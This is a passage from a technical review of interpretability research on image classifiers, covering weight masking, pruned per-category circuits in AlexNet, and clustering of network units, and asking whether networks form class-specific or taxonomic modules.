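Most of the evidence for a dog comes from B, which cats also use and which remains intact, but losing A is still enough to change the answer. If most photographs of dogs were like this one, accuracy on dogs would fall almost to zero even though the two classes share their most important channel. The size of the loss therefore doesn't measure how much of the wiring is exclusive to one class, so the result is compatible with the large overlaps between CIFAR-10 classes that Gan and colleagues found by tracing paths.

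The experiment shows that some weights before the last layer affect one class's score much more than the other classes' scores, because otherwise the procedure couldn't suppress one class without harming the rest. To find out whether the network has also lost its information about dogs, one could train a new linear classifier on the masked network's last hidden layer, using all ten classes. If the new classifier recognised dogs well, the masking would have removed little more than the tendency to answer "dog".

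Csordás and colleagues' experiment with two separate additions gives another reason for caution about the outer layers. They removed an LSTM's hidden-layer weights for the first sum and applied the reference mask to its input and output layers. Accuracy was 16% on the first sum and 97% on the second. But when they left the input and output layers complete, accuracy was around 90% on both sums, even without the hidden weights for the first. The network apparently contained spare subnetworks that the reference mask had disconnected. The image experiments also apply the reference mask to the last layer, so they could miss spare subnetworks.

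### Where the errors go

The confusion matrices show which answers replace the missing class. The table gives the two largest increases for each class in ResNet-110, in percentage points.

| Class left out | Largest increase | Second largest |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Bird, 40 | Ship, 21 |
| Automobile | Truck, 84 | Ship, 8 |
| Ship | Airplane, 62 | Automobile, 15 |
| Truck | Automobile, 69 | Airplane, 15 |
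| Bird | Airplane, 25 | Cat, 19 |
| Cat | Dog, 52 | Frog, 10 |
| Deer | Bird, 23 | Dog, 22 |
| Dog | Cat, 63 | Bird, 9 |
| Frog | Bird, 35 | Cat, 33 |
| Horse | Dog, 41 | Deer, 26 |

Most of the errors stay within the same group, animals or vehicles. These errors make up 86% of the total increase, compared with 47% if the errors had been spread evenly over the other nine classes. The share is also 86% in the small network with dropout.

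But animals tend to look alike, and so do vehicles, so this agreement with the taxonomy could come from appearance. Cases where taxonomy and appearance predict different errors are more informative. Airplanes are mistaken for birds about twice as often as for ships, and birds are most often mistaken for airplanes. Csordás and colleagues attribute the confusion of airplanes with birds and ships to their blue backgrounds. Horses and deer are both hoofed mammals, yet ResNet-110 labels horses as dogs more often than as deer. The small network does the opposite, so the ResNet-110 result may not mean much. Overall, the errors seem to follow appearance and setting, and they match the taxonomy where appearance and setting do.

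Csordás and colleagues suggest that classes replace each other because they rely on similar shared features. That may be true, but the matrices can't establish it, because they show only which classes get similar scores, not how the network computes those scores. If the mask only suppressed the dog score, each photograph of a dog would go to the class with the second-highest score. In ResNet-110, the most common replacement for every class is also the complete network's most common mistake for that class, or tied for it. One could get almost the same matrices from the complete network by forbidding one answer.

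A better test of shared wiring, which Csordás and colleagues do not run, would compare the masks themselves. The repeatability check already produced masks for pairs of classes, so one could measure whether a mask for cats and deer overlaps more with one for dogs and horses than with one for ships and trucks. They also do not look for modules at the level of superclasses. One could do so by training one mask on the six animals and another on the four vehicles, then removing each group's exclusive weights in turn.

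### Specialisation without reuse

The image experiments are part of a broader study by Csordás and colleagues, who think a modular network should use different modules for very different functions (specialisation) and the same module whenever it has to perform the same function (reuse). They conclude that typical networks tend to specialise but do not reuse modules.

Evidence for specialisation comes from networks trained both to add and to multiply, using the same inputs and outputs. The two operations shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers. When a feedforward network kept only the weights for addition, it gave the sum 99% of the time even when the task was to multiply.

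However, the separation is far from complete, and by the standard of a double dissociation these networks don't have two modules. Removing the addition weights from the feedforward network left accuracy at 13% on addition and 69% on multiplication. Removing the multiplication weights left it at 20% on addition and 17% on multiplication. In the LSTM, either removal severely reduced accuracy on both operations.

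The evidence against reuse is clearer. The network with two separate additions learned addition twice, although one adder could have served both. In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits whose pixels they shuffled in a new way for each task. A new first layer could have undone the shuffling, so the network could have reused the later layers. Yet tasks shared less than 20% of their weights as long as the network had free capacity.

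Csordás and colleagues suspect that reuse is difficult because the same weights have to both move information and transform it. To use one adder for two sums, a network must deliver each pair of numbers to it in the same form, and learning a second adder may be easier. They found that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

All classes in an image classifier share the same input pixels but have separate outputs, so if the same rule applies, exclusive weights should be concentrated in the late layers. Exclusive weights may also do the same thing for different classes. A network could learn to detect fur once for cats and again for dogs, just as one network learned addition twice.

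Later work suggests that specialisation arises only under certain conditions. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman studied networks built from two dense halves, using weight masks as one of three measures of specialisation. The halves specialised only when there were extremely few connections between them. With even a moderate number, their functions became entangled.

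Csordás and colleagues also warn that their image results may not carry over to much larger datasets unless the network grows too. In the digit experiment, tasks began to share weights once the network ran out of free ones. ResNet-110 has plenty of room to give each of ten classes its own weights, but a network of the same size would have far less room per class if it had to recognise 1,000.

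## A pruned circuit for each of AlexNet's 1,000 categories

Csordás and colleagues' masks covered ten classes. A group at Harvard University has extracted a separate circuit from AlexNet for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Researchers can therefore compare 499,500 pairs of circuits and count how many categories use each connection.

*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) introduced a method that prunes kernels to find the part of a network that computes a single channel. A kernel is the small grid of weights that connects one channel to one channel in the next layer. The group later adapted this method.

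### Scoring and removing connections

Hamblin and colleagues score each kernel by how much it seems to affect the target channel. They multiply the kernel's output by its gradient, as Khakzar and colleagues do with units, and average the absolute value of the product over all positions.

They add up each kernel's scores over many images and remove the lowest-scoring kernels. They don't retrain the remaining weights, so the circuit consists only of connections that the network already had.

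They tested the method on 60 channels in each of several classifiers, including AlexNet and ResNet-18. It preserved the channels' responses better than keeping the kernels with the largest weights. Some channels needed only a small fraction of the kernels leading to them. For one in AlexNet's third layer, 13 of 12,864 were enough to produce similar responses.

In one experiment, they found a channel in AlexNet's fifth layer that responded to both terrier faces and metal cylinders, and they extracted a circuit for each kind of image. The two circuits used much the same kernels in the first layer but diverged in later ones. As a control, they mixed the images, split them randomly into two halves and extracted a circuit for each half. Those two circuits overlapped heavily in every layer, so the difference between the terrier and cylinder circuits did not come from using different photographs.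 This AlexNet had received extra training that pushed many of its kernels towards zero, which may have made its circuits easier to separate.

Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, applied the idea to AlexNet's output units, each of which holds the score of one category. They ranked connections by multiplying the signal each one carries by the gradient of the category's score and averaging the result over images. Four images per category were enough for a stable ranking. They then removed connections, starting with the lowest-ranked, first in the fully connected layers and then in the convolutional ones, until the circuit became too inaccurate.

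### Circuit substitution accuracy

Andrade and Konkle decide when to stop pruning by measuring circuit substitution accuracy. For the beagle circuit, they run the complete network on an image but replace only its beagle score with the score from the pruned circuit. The measure is the share of beagle images that the network then labels "beagle", minus the share of other images that it labels "beagle".

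The subtraction is needed because a circuit that answered "beagle" to everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Results without it can be very misleading, as *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) shows. They extracted circuits for 100 ImageNet classes from ResNet-101 and tested each one only on images of its own class. The best circuits reached 95% accuracy, compared with 78% for the full network. On a collection of unusually difficult photographs, the circuits reached 94% and the full network 7%. Removing channels is unlikely to have made the network so much better at recognising these objects. The circuits may instead have kept the evidence for their own class and lost much of the evidence for competing classes.

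However, Andrade and Konkle's correction may be too weak to solve this problem. They choose each circuit using 20 images from every category, so the beagle circuit is tested on 20 images of beagles and 19,980 other images. If each share is computed within its own group of images, one additional correct answer adds as much to the score as 999 false alarms subtract from it. (Dividing the false alarms by the number of "beagle" answers instead would give a network that is right about half the time a score near zero, which doesn't fit the published figures.)

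| | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beagle images labelled "beagle" | 11 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Other images labelled "beagle" | 10 of 19,980 | 1,000 of 19,980 |
| Circuit substitution accuracy | 55% | 65% |
| Share of "beagle" answers that are correct | 52% | 1.4% |

Circuit 2 gets the higher score in this invented example, although almost all of its "beagle" answers are wrong. The procedure somewhat favours such circuits. Pruning can shift a unit's activation up or down for every image, so Andrade and Konkle add a constant to the circuit's output and train that constant to maximise circuit substitution accuracy. A higher constant produces more "beagle" answers, both correct and incorrect. A fair comparison would require tuning the same constant in the unpruned network.

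The substitution also limits what "accurate" means. A beagle circuit is accurate if its score compares well with the complete network's scores for the other 999 categories. A network containing only that circuit would have no other scores to compare with the beagle score.

### Three versions and three sizes

The Harvard group has published results from three versions of the method. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025) reported the first in May 2025, and the two-page paper by Andrade and Konkle followed later that year. *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits* (Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez, 2026) changed how the method chooses connections to remove.

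| Version | Share of connections kept | Accuracy compared with the full network |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 5.0% (median) | 85% as high |
| May 2025, at peak accuracy | 13.3% (median) | 188% as high (median) |
| Later in 2025 | 54.7% (average) | 47.5% against 52.3% |
| 2026 | 6% | 2% higher |

Andrade and Konkle report the figure in the third row as an average sparsity of 45.3%. They don't define sparsity, but they describe increasing it until accuracy falls too far, so it must mean the share removed. Hamblin and colleagues use the same word for the share kept. Circuit sizes varied between categories, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points.

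The circuits in the first and third rows differ in size by a factor of eleven, although they come from the same kind of network and most of the same researchers. Those in the third row are somewhat more accurate, which requires a larger circuit, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the gap. Differences in the accuracy measure, the images and the order of pruning could all contribute. Because the sizes vary so much, no single figure can be taken as the amount of AlexNet that a category needs.

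The peak of 188% also needs an explanation. If the full network recognises a category half the time, this would mean an accuracy of 94%. Andrade and colleagues suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways, and that pruning removes the conflict. This may be right, but a circuit that had lost its inhibition would also output "beagle" more readily, which would raise its score on a measure that gives little weight to false alarms. Reporting hits and false alarms separately would help distinguish these explanations.

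### Keeping excitation and inhibition in balance

The main change in 2026 was sign-aware pruning, which removes positive and negative links separately. Negative links can be essential to what a unit detects. Liu and colleagues give the example of a car detector in the classifier InceptionV1. Windows above and wheels below excite it, while the same features in the opposite positions inhibit it. Without the inhibition, the detector would respond to windows and wheels in any arrangement.

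Suppose six links contribute +5, +2, −3, −1, −1 and −1 to the beagle score, for a total of 1, and a pruning rule must remove three of them.

| Rule | Links removed | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score first, keeping the signs | −3, −1, −1 | 6 |
| Smallest absolute score first | −1, −1, −1 | 4 |
| Weakest half of the positive links and weakest half of the negative links | +2, −1, −1 | 1 |

Hamblin and colleagues use absolute scores. Andrade and Konkle do not mention taking absolute values, and if they kept the signs, their procedure would remove the strongest inhibition first. In the example, either rule makes the unit too active. The trainable constant could subtract the excess, but only by the same amount for every image, so it couldn't replace a link that inhibits the beagle score strongly for basset hounds and only slightly for beagles. Sign-aware pruning keeps more of this selective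 inhibition, which may also make silent units less likely to become active and dominate.

The second change concerns how much to remove from each layer. Hamblin and colleagues had already found that this depends on how the scores are scaled. With the original scores, their circuits kept almost every kernel in AlexNet's first layer. Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 within each layer reduced this to 35–60% of the kernels. The circuits then preserved some channels' responses better and others worse.

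The 2026 version instead uses a marginal loss to determine where to prune. This is roughly how much worse the circuit gets when it loses a little more of a given layer. If removing another 1% of layer 2 lowers accuracy by a point, and removing another 1% of layer 6 lowers it by a tenth of a point, the next cut should come from layer 6. Marginal loss is better for comparing layers than raw scores, which can be larger in one layer than in another for reasons unrelated to importance.

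Work on transformers shows that the answer also depends on whether one counts nodes or edges. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but not Simpler*, trained masks to find circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in DeiT-III, a vision transformer. The circuits kept 29% of the nodes and 32% of the edges between them. Zhang then removed 70% of the transformer's weights, retrained it briefly and extracted new circuits, which kept 42% of the nodes but only 13% of the edges.

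### What the layer densities show

The 2026 circuits keep about 93% of the weights in AlexNet's first layer. This share falls through the convolutional layers to 5.2% in layer 6, the first of the three fully connected layers. The pattern fits the usual view that early layers detect edges and colours useful for almost any category, while later layers detect more specific features.

The 6% figure also reflects the design of AlexNet. According to *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology* (2026), layers 6 and 7 together hold about 54.5 million parameters. That is roughly nine-tenths of the network, so if the figure counts weights, it mostly describes these two layers. The five convolutional layers have about 2.5 million weights, so a circuit could keep all of them and add only four percentage points to its overall density.

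Layers 6 and 7 are also much larger than they need to be. The same study pruned them to 1.29 million weights, or 2.4%, and retrained what was left. The network still classified 53.3% of images correctly across all 1,000 categories, compared with 56.6% for the original AlexNet that Hamblin and colleagues used. Retraining lets the remaining weights compensate for the removed ones, so this doesn't show that the original network used only 2.4% of the weights in these layers. But if a network with so few weights can be nearly as accurate across all the categories, a density of 5.2% for one category is weak evidence that its wiring is specialised.

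Andrade and colleagues report that shared wiring declines from layer to layer. Some decline is inevitable, because the overlap expected by chance at each layer's density falls from 0.87 in layer 1 to 0.03 in layer 6. Comparing the measured overlap with chance in each layer would show how much of the decline chance doesn't explain.

The median link in layer 6 appears in only 3 of the 1,000 circuits. Since the average circuit contains 5.2% of the layer's links, the average link must appear in 52 circuits. If each circuit were a random selection of links, the median would also be about 52. The links are therefore used very unequally, and a minority of them appear in a great many circuits. The abstract does not say whether the median includes links that appear in no circuit. If it leaves them out, the average for the remaining links is above 52 and the inequality is even greater.

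The figures don't establish that different categories have largely separate wiring in layer 6, although the median suggests it. Two hypothetical layers illustrate why.

| | Layer with a common core | Layer without one |
|---|---|---|
| Links that appear in 3 circuits | 95.1% | 51% |
| Remaining links | 4.9%, each in all 1,000 circuits | 49%, each in 103 circuits |
| Average number of circuits per link | 52 | 52 |
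| Median number of circuits per link | 3 | 3 |
| Typical Jaccard overlap of two circuits | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The density and median that Andrade and colleagues report fit two different hypothetical layers. In one, every circuit consists almost entirely of the same core, so any two circuits are nearly identical. In the other, two circuits typically have little in common. The full distribution of how many circuits each link belongs to would show which layer AlexNet resembles more.

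The overlaps published in 2025 suggest that the circuits share a lot, but they come from the much denser circuits. Andrade and Konkle computed the Jaccard overlap of every pair and found that most pairs were highly similar, while some categories had very distinct circuits. At a density of 54.7%, random circuits would already overlap by about 0.38. Differences in circuit size could account for some of the low values.

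### Links for animate and inanimate categories

Andrade and colleagues also combined the circuits into animate and inanimate groups and compared how much each group used each link. The groups became more separate through the early convolutional layers. In the later fully connected layers, the links fell into two clusters, and many served one group almost exclusively. Of the results so far, this comes closest to showing separate wiring for two superclasses.

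The finding may be compatible with the nearly equal overlaps that Gan and colleagues found in AlexNet, because they counted units rather than links. Layers 6 and 7 contain most of AlexNet's links but very few of its units, so a sharp division there could dominate a comparison of links and barely affect a comparison of units.

Part of the division between animate and inanimate links could arise simply because the links are rarely used. A link that appears in only one circuit has to be exclusively animate or inanimate. The table shows how often links that appear in several circuits would be exclusive by chance, assuming that 45% of the circuits are animate and that a link is equally likely to appear in either kind.

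| Number of circuits that use the link | Chance that all are on the same side |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 10 | 0.3% |

If half of the links in layer 6 appear in three circuits or fewer, many of them will look exclusive to animals or to artefacts by chance, even if the network doesn't distinguish between the two. Chance can't explain a link that appears in the circuits for 50 animals and no artefacts. It also poorly explains the separation in the early convolutional layers, where most links appear in many circuits. Andrade and colleagues could settle whether the division is due to chance by plotting it only for widely used links, or by shuffling the categories between the two groups and recomputing it.

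Even if the division passes these checks, it is a single coarse split. A taxonomy would require further divisions nested inside it, such as links that serve mammals but not birds, and among those, links that serve dogs but not cats. A link used only for 60 dog breeds and a link used for 60 assorted animals would both count as animate in this analysis, so the split can't distinguish a network with finer groups from one without them. It also doesn't show that the links represent being alive, since a link that carries information about fur or foliage would also serve mostly animals.

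### Tests still missing

The results from May 2025 and 2026 appear only in conference abstracts, and no full paper seems to have followed by October 2026. The abstracts don't report overlaps for finer superclasses. Calculating them would take little extra computation, since the 1,000 circuits have already been extracted. For each layer, one could check whether the circuits for two kinds of dog overlap more than those for a dog and a bird, and whether the circuits for two vehicles overlap more than those for a vehicle and a musical instrument. Pairs that look alike but are unrelated, such as a soccer ball and a football helmet, would help to show whether overlap reflects category or appearance.

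The overlaps also need a realistic upper limit, because even two circuits for the same category may not match completely. Anani and colleagues found that a class's circuit can change when a few of the example images change. They therefore extract the circuit from 1,000 random subsets of the images, leaving each image out 60% of the time, and keep only channels chosen in more than 95% of the runs. Repeating the AlexNet extraction with different scoring images would show how much two circuits for beagles differ.

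Random circuits with the same density in each layer would provide the lower limit for both overlap and accuracy. They would probably classify very badly, so a harder control would be to use another category's wiring. One could compute the beagle score using the poodle circuit in every layer except the last, then repeat the test with the truck circuit. If the truck circuit worked almost as well, the wiring before the output would not be specific to beagles, however few links it contained.

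It is also unclear whether the results would hold in other architectures. ResNet-50 has no counterpart to AlexNet's layers 6 and 7, because its convolutional layers lead almost directly to the output. The division between animate and inanimate links might appear in its last convolutional layers or not at all. Zhang's 100 transformer circuits cover 13 semantic groups and could provide another comparison, but Zhang examined their size and accuracy, not whether circuits from the same group overlap more.

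No one has run a lesion test on the exclusive links. One could look for a double dissociation by removing the links in layer 6 that serve only animate categories and, separately, those that serve only inanimate ones. Accuracy might hardly change in either case if other links can make up for the loss, or if accuracy depends mostly on the minority of links that are widely shared.

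## Groups of units found without class labels

Tracing and pruning both start from a class and look for the parts of the network it depends on. Researchers can instead divide the network's units into groups without using the classes, then remove each group and see which classes lose accuracy. If the network has a module for animals, removing one of the groups should lower accuracy mainly on animal classes, even if nobody thought to look for such a module.

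### Turning a network into a graph

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, find groups using only the network's weights. They represent the network as a graph whose nodes are units. Each edge joins two units in neighbouring layers, and its strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. In a convolutional network, the nodes are channels, and the strength of an edge is the sum of the absolute weights in the kernel connecting the two channels.

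For convolutional networks, the graph leaves out the final fully connected layers. In AlexNet, those are the layers where Andrade and colleagues found links that served mostly animate or mostly inanimate categories, so the graph could not show a division of that kind.

A good division puts strong edges inside groups and leaves only weak ones between them. Filan and colleagues score a division into k groups with a measure called the normalised cut, or n-cut:

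n-cut(X₁, …, Xₖ) = Σ W(Xᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ) is the total strength of the edges that leave group Xᵢ. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the sum of the strengths of all edges at each unit in the group, so an edge inside the group counts twice, once from each end. Dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share of a group's edge strength that leaves it. A network with k disconnected parts would score 0.

For example, a network might have three layers of two units each. Units A1 and B1 feed into A2 and B2, which feed into A3 and B3.

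| Edges | Strength of each |
|---|---|
| A1–A2, B1–B2 | 2 |
| A2–A3, B2–B3 | 5 |
| A1–B2, B1–A2, A2–B3, B2–A3 | 1 |

The edges at A1 add up to 3, those at A2 to 9 and those at A3 to 6, so the three A units have a volume of 18. The B units have the same volume.

| Division | Total strength of the edges cut | n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| A units; B units | 4 | 4/18 + 4/18 = 0.44 |
| A1 alone; the other five | 3 | 3/3 + 3/33 = 1.09 |
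| A1, B2, A3; B1, A2, B3 | 14 | 14/18 + 14/18 = 1.56 |

Separating A1 from all the other units cuts the least edge strength, but the n-cut is high because all of A1's edges then lead out of its group. Without dividing by the volumes, the best division would often separate one weakly connected unit from all the others.

A real network has too many possible divisions to try them all, so Filan and colleagues use an approximate method called spectral clustering. If A is the matrix of edge strengths and D is the diagonal matrix of each unit's total edge strength, the method calculates the k eigenvectors of D⁻¹(D − A) with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every unit, and strongly connected units tend to get similar numbers. In the example, the first eigenvector assigns the same number to every unit, so it doesn't help divide them. The second assigns 0.58, 1.00 and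 1.15 to A1, A2 and A3, and the negatives of these numbers to the B units. A standard clustering algorithm then groups units with similar numbers, which here separates the A units from the B units.

### Trained networks compared with shuffled ones

In any network with unequal weights, some ways of dividing the units will score better than others. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer, clustered the shuffled network in the same way and compared the scores. They divided each network into 12 groups and made 100 shuffled versions of each of six ImageNet classifiers. The table converts their n-cuts into the average share of edge strength that leaves a group.

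| Network | Trained | Shuffled (average) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| VGG-19 | 61.1% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 65.8% | 70.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 52.7% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

Every trained network had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled versions, so chance is a poor explanation. But the differences are small. In ResNet-50, the trained network is only half a percentage point of edge strength below the shuffled average, though this equals about 60 standard deviations because the shuffled versions hardly differ from each other. In the two VGG networks and ResNet-18, more than 60% of a typical group's edge strength leads to other groups, so these networks are not made of nearly separate parts.

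The deeper networks' low n-cuts probably reflect their design more than what they learned. Filan and colleagues attribute Inception-V3's low n-cut to its modular architecture. A deep network can also get a low n-cut if the groups are blocks of neighbouring layers, which would process images of every class. Suppose the total edge strength between each pair of neighbouring layers is the same. A block of four layers has three sets of internal edges, which count twice, and one set leaving at each end, so only 25% of its edge strength leads out. Shuffling within layers keeps such blocks intact, which would explain why shuffled deep networks have n-cuts almost as low as trained ones.

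### Pruning, dropout and what the network learns

Filan and colleagues trained smaller networks to find out what makes a network easier to divide. The following results are for fully connected networks that recognise handwritten digits. Pruning gradually removed 90% of the weights during training, leaving a density of 0.1.

| Training | Edge strength leaving a group | Same, after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
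| Standard | 83.5% | 84.7% |
| With dropout | 83.1% | 85.8% |
| With pruning | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| With both | 69.6% | 77.1% |

Pruning lowers the n-cut, but most of the drop also appears after shuffling, because a network with few connections is easier to divide however they are arranged. Dropout widens the gap between trained and shuffled networks, especially when combined with pruning. Lange also found that dropout increases separation, as did Csordás and colleagues.

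The results for convolutional networks are less consistent. A version of VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 with both dropout and pruning had 52.8% of edge strength leaving its groups, compared with 66.5% after shuffling. The same network trained with neither had 68.2%, compared with 31.8% after shuffling, so its trained arrangement of weights made it much harder to divide than the shuffled one. A low n-cut can also be misleading. Some of the digit networks scored close to zero because a few small groups of units had become nearly disconnected from the rest, and Filan and colleagues retrained those networks.

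Learning seems to create some of the structure. Networks trained on more randomly labelled random images than they could memorise were no easier to divide than their shuffled versions. When Filan and colleagues reduced the set to 3,000 images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised it and were easier to divide than their shuffled versions. After pruning, 72.9% of edge strength left a group, compared with 76.3% after shuffling, which is similar to the result for the pruned digit networks. Random images have no categories, so groups in the wiring aren't evidence that a network is divided by category.

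An experiment by Filan and colleagues comes close to testing whether different kinds of object get different parts of a network. They trained networks on five classes of handwritten digits and five classes of vertical-line pictures. If each kind of picture had its own region, such a network should be easier to divide, and so have a lower n-cut, than one trained on either kind alone. Its n-cut was 8.26, between 7.36 for lines alone and 8.88 for digits alone. Networks trained with dropout showed the same pattern. The line pictures are artificial and easy to classify, so the network may not need a large region for them, but digits and lines look less alike than most animals and vehicles do.

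Networks can work with much clearer divisions between groups of units than they normally develop. Filan and colleagues assigned each hidden unit to one of ten groups before training, then strengthened the initial weights within groups and weakened those between them. After training and pruning, only 47.9% of edge strength left a group, and accuracy on digits was about the same as before. The method worked much less well in convolutional networks.

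### Removing each group

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) use lesions to test whether a group has its own function. They cluster each ImageNet network into 32 groups and split any group that spans several layers into one group per layer. They remove each group by setting all weights into and out of its units to zero, and do the same with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

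For each lesion, they record the overall loss of accuracy and the class range, which is the largest loss for any class minus the smallest. If removing a group lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on beagles and 2 on trucks, and all other classes fall in between, the class range is 28.

Hod and colleagues compare each group's result x with the average μ of its random counterparts by calculating 2x/(x + μ), then average this over all groups to get an effect size. The effect size is 1 if the groups behave like random ones and can't exceed 2. It would be 1.2 if every group did 50% more damage than its random counterparts.

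They built the graph from either the weights or the correlations between units' activations, and clustered either the whole network at once or one layer at a time.

| Network | Graph | Clustering | Effect size, overall loss | Effect size, class range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Weights | Whole network | 1.21 | 0.79 |
| VGG-16 | Weights | By layer | 1.17 | 0.83 |
| VGG-16 | Activations | Whole network | 1.13 | 0.86 |
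| VGG-16 | Activations | By layer | 1.06 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-18 | Weights | Whole network | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-18 | Weights | By layer | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-18 | Activations | Whole network | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-18 | Activations | By layer | 0.97–0.98 | 0.97 |

In VGG-16, removing a group typically lowers accuracy more than removing random units does, but the loss is spread more evenly over the classes. Removing a module for particular classes or superclasses would instead concentrate the loss in fewer classes. In ResNet-18, the average group is no more important than a random one. In both networks, however, more groups than expected by chance ranked near the top when compared with random groups, so some groups seem to matter more than random ones.

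A group of units can also be more important than a random group without having a special function. If several units do the same job, removing one does little harm because the others remain, but removing all of them at once does a lot. Clustering is likely to put such duplicates in the same group, whereas a random group would rarely contain all of them. Hod and colleagues doubt that duplication is the full explanation, because correlated activations should identify duplicates better than weights do, yet the groups based on activations were not consistently more important than those based on weights.

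The only significant class-range results were in a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 and clustered by weights. Removing some of its groups hurt accuracy on certain classes unusually badly, although the average effect size was only 0.41 when the whole network was clustered at once. Those groups would be worth examining as possible modules.

Hod and colleagues did not test whether the classes that lose the most accuracy are taxonomic relatives, and the class range can't show whether they are. If removing a group lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points on each of the 120 dog breeds and leaves every other class unharmed, the class range is 20, and it would be the same if the 120 classes were unrelated. The range also depends on the two most extreme losses, which may be flukes when there are 1,000 classes. If there are 50 test photographs per class, one photograph changes the accuracy of its class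 by two points.

Each lesion already gives a loss for every class, which is enough data for a better test. For each group, one could average the losses within each superclass and check whether these averages differ more than they do when the class labels are shuffled. A group whose lesion mainly affected dog classes would stand out even if no single breed had an extreme loss.

Hod and colleagues also generated images to activate all the units in a group as strongly as possible. In VGG-16 and VGG-19, these images activated the groups 9–22% more strongly than similar images activated random groups (converted from average effect sizes of 1.04–1.10). But the network was hardly any more certain about the class of these images. This suggests that units in a group tend to respond to related visual features without being specific to a class.

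The method can find a division when the task provides a clear one. Hod and colleagues trained networks to add two digits shown side by side and give the last digit of the sum. Almost all the groups in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image or the other. The two halves contain independent information that the network has to process before combining it. Photographs of animals and vehicles give a classifier no comparable separation between its inputs.

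### Taxonomies from co-activation graphs

A co-activation graph links units that tend to be active on the same images. In *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*, Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues use such graphs to derive statements of the form "A is a kind of B" from a classifier. Their graph includes the output units, which each represent a class.

One method builds a graph whose nodes are units. It averages each channel's activations over its positions, then calculates Spearman's rank correlation between every pair of units over a set of test images. It joins two units with an edge only if their correlation is above 0.3. An algorithm then turns each node into a list of numbers so that nodes with similar connections get similar lists. Starting with each node as its own cluster, the method repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one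 is left, which produces a tree.

The clusters have no names at this point. To name them, Horta and colleagues compare each cluster with each WordNet category using

F = 2s / (c + t)

where s is the number of classes the cluster and the category share, c is the size of the cluster and t is the size of the category. A cluster of five classes that contains four of the six kinds of bird scores 8/11, or 0.73, for "bird". They pair clusters with categories so that the total score is as high as possible, and drop the clusters left without a name.

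Semantic adequacy is the agreement between the resulting tree and WordNet. It uses the same F-score, now counting the statements that the two trees share. Suppose WordNet classifies beagles and poodles as dogs, and dogs and trout as animals, while the extracted tree makes one mistake by placing poodles directly under animals.

| | Direct statements | All statements that follow |
|---|---|---|
| In WordNet | 4 | 6 |
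| In the extracted tree | 4 | 5 |
| In both | 3 | 5 |
| F-score | 6/8 = 0.75 | 10/11 = 0.91 |

The direct score penalises the tree for missing the step from poodle to dog. The transitive score also includes indirect statements, so "a poodle is an animal" counts as correct.

Horta and colleagues tested VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and VGG-16 and ResNet-152 on ImageNet. They also trained versions of the two ResNets with extra outputs for broader groups, as Alsallakh and colleagues had done with AlexNet. In the trained networks, classes that were closer in WordNet had more similar lists of numbers. Horta and colleagues describe the F-scores as reasonable for networks that were not trained on a hierarchy. The ResNets with extra outputs had significantly higher transitive scores than the ordinary networks, which is unsurprising because they were trained on the broader groups.

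VGG-16 did no better than any other network. Filus and Domańska, however, compared the weights of the output units and found that VGG networks agreed most closely with WordNet. How closely a network follows the taxonomy therefore seems to depend on how one extracts the tree.

Semantic adequacy is evidence that a network's representations are hierarchical, but it provides little information about groups of internal units. The beagle and poodle output units have correlated scores because photographs of either breed tend to raise both. Since the graph includes edges between output units, those correlations alone might produce much of the tree. Repeating the analysis without these edges would show how much the internal units contribute.

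Naming the clusters with WordNet also favours agreement with WordNet. A cluster of sharks, scuba divers and coral reefs could only get a biological name or none, even if the network groups classes by setting. Horta and colleagues scored an untrained VGG-16 as a lower limit, which helps show how much agreement the naming step produces by itself.

### Why wiring and joint activity can disagree

A graph built from weights and one built from activations can give different groups for the same network. Suppose that unit P adds two inputs, x + y, and unit Q subtracts one from the other, x − y. Both have the same two inputs with weights of the same size, so their wiring looks identical once the signs are gone. If x and y vary independently and by the same amount, the activations of P and Q are completely uncorrelated:

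cov(x + y, x − y) = var(x) − var(y) = 0

(This ignores the ReLU, which would change the exact figure.) Conversely, a unit that detects fur and one that detects grass may share few connections but still be active together, because many photographs show animals on grass. A strong connection can also have little effect if the unit it comes from is rarely active.

Groups based on activity depend on the choice of photographs. If all the animals appeared on plain backgrounds, units that respond to fur and grass would no longer be active together, but the network's weights would be unchanged. This makes it hard to tell whether a co-activation group reflects a category or a common setting.

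Hod and colleagues found no consistent advantage for either graph in their lesion tests. In the VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, however, a single generated image could activate the activity-based groups much more strongly than random groups (effect sizes of 1.33 and 1.38), while the effect sizes for the weight-based groups were only 0.87 and 1.01. Activity-based groups seem better at collecting units that respond to the same features, as expected from how they are built.

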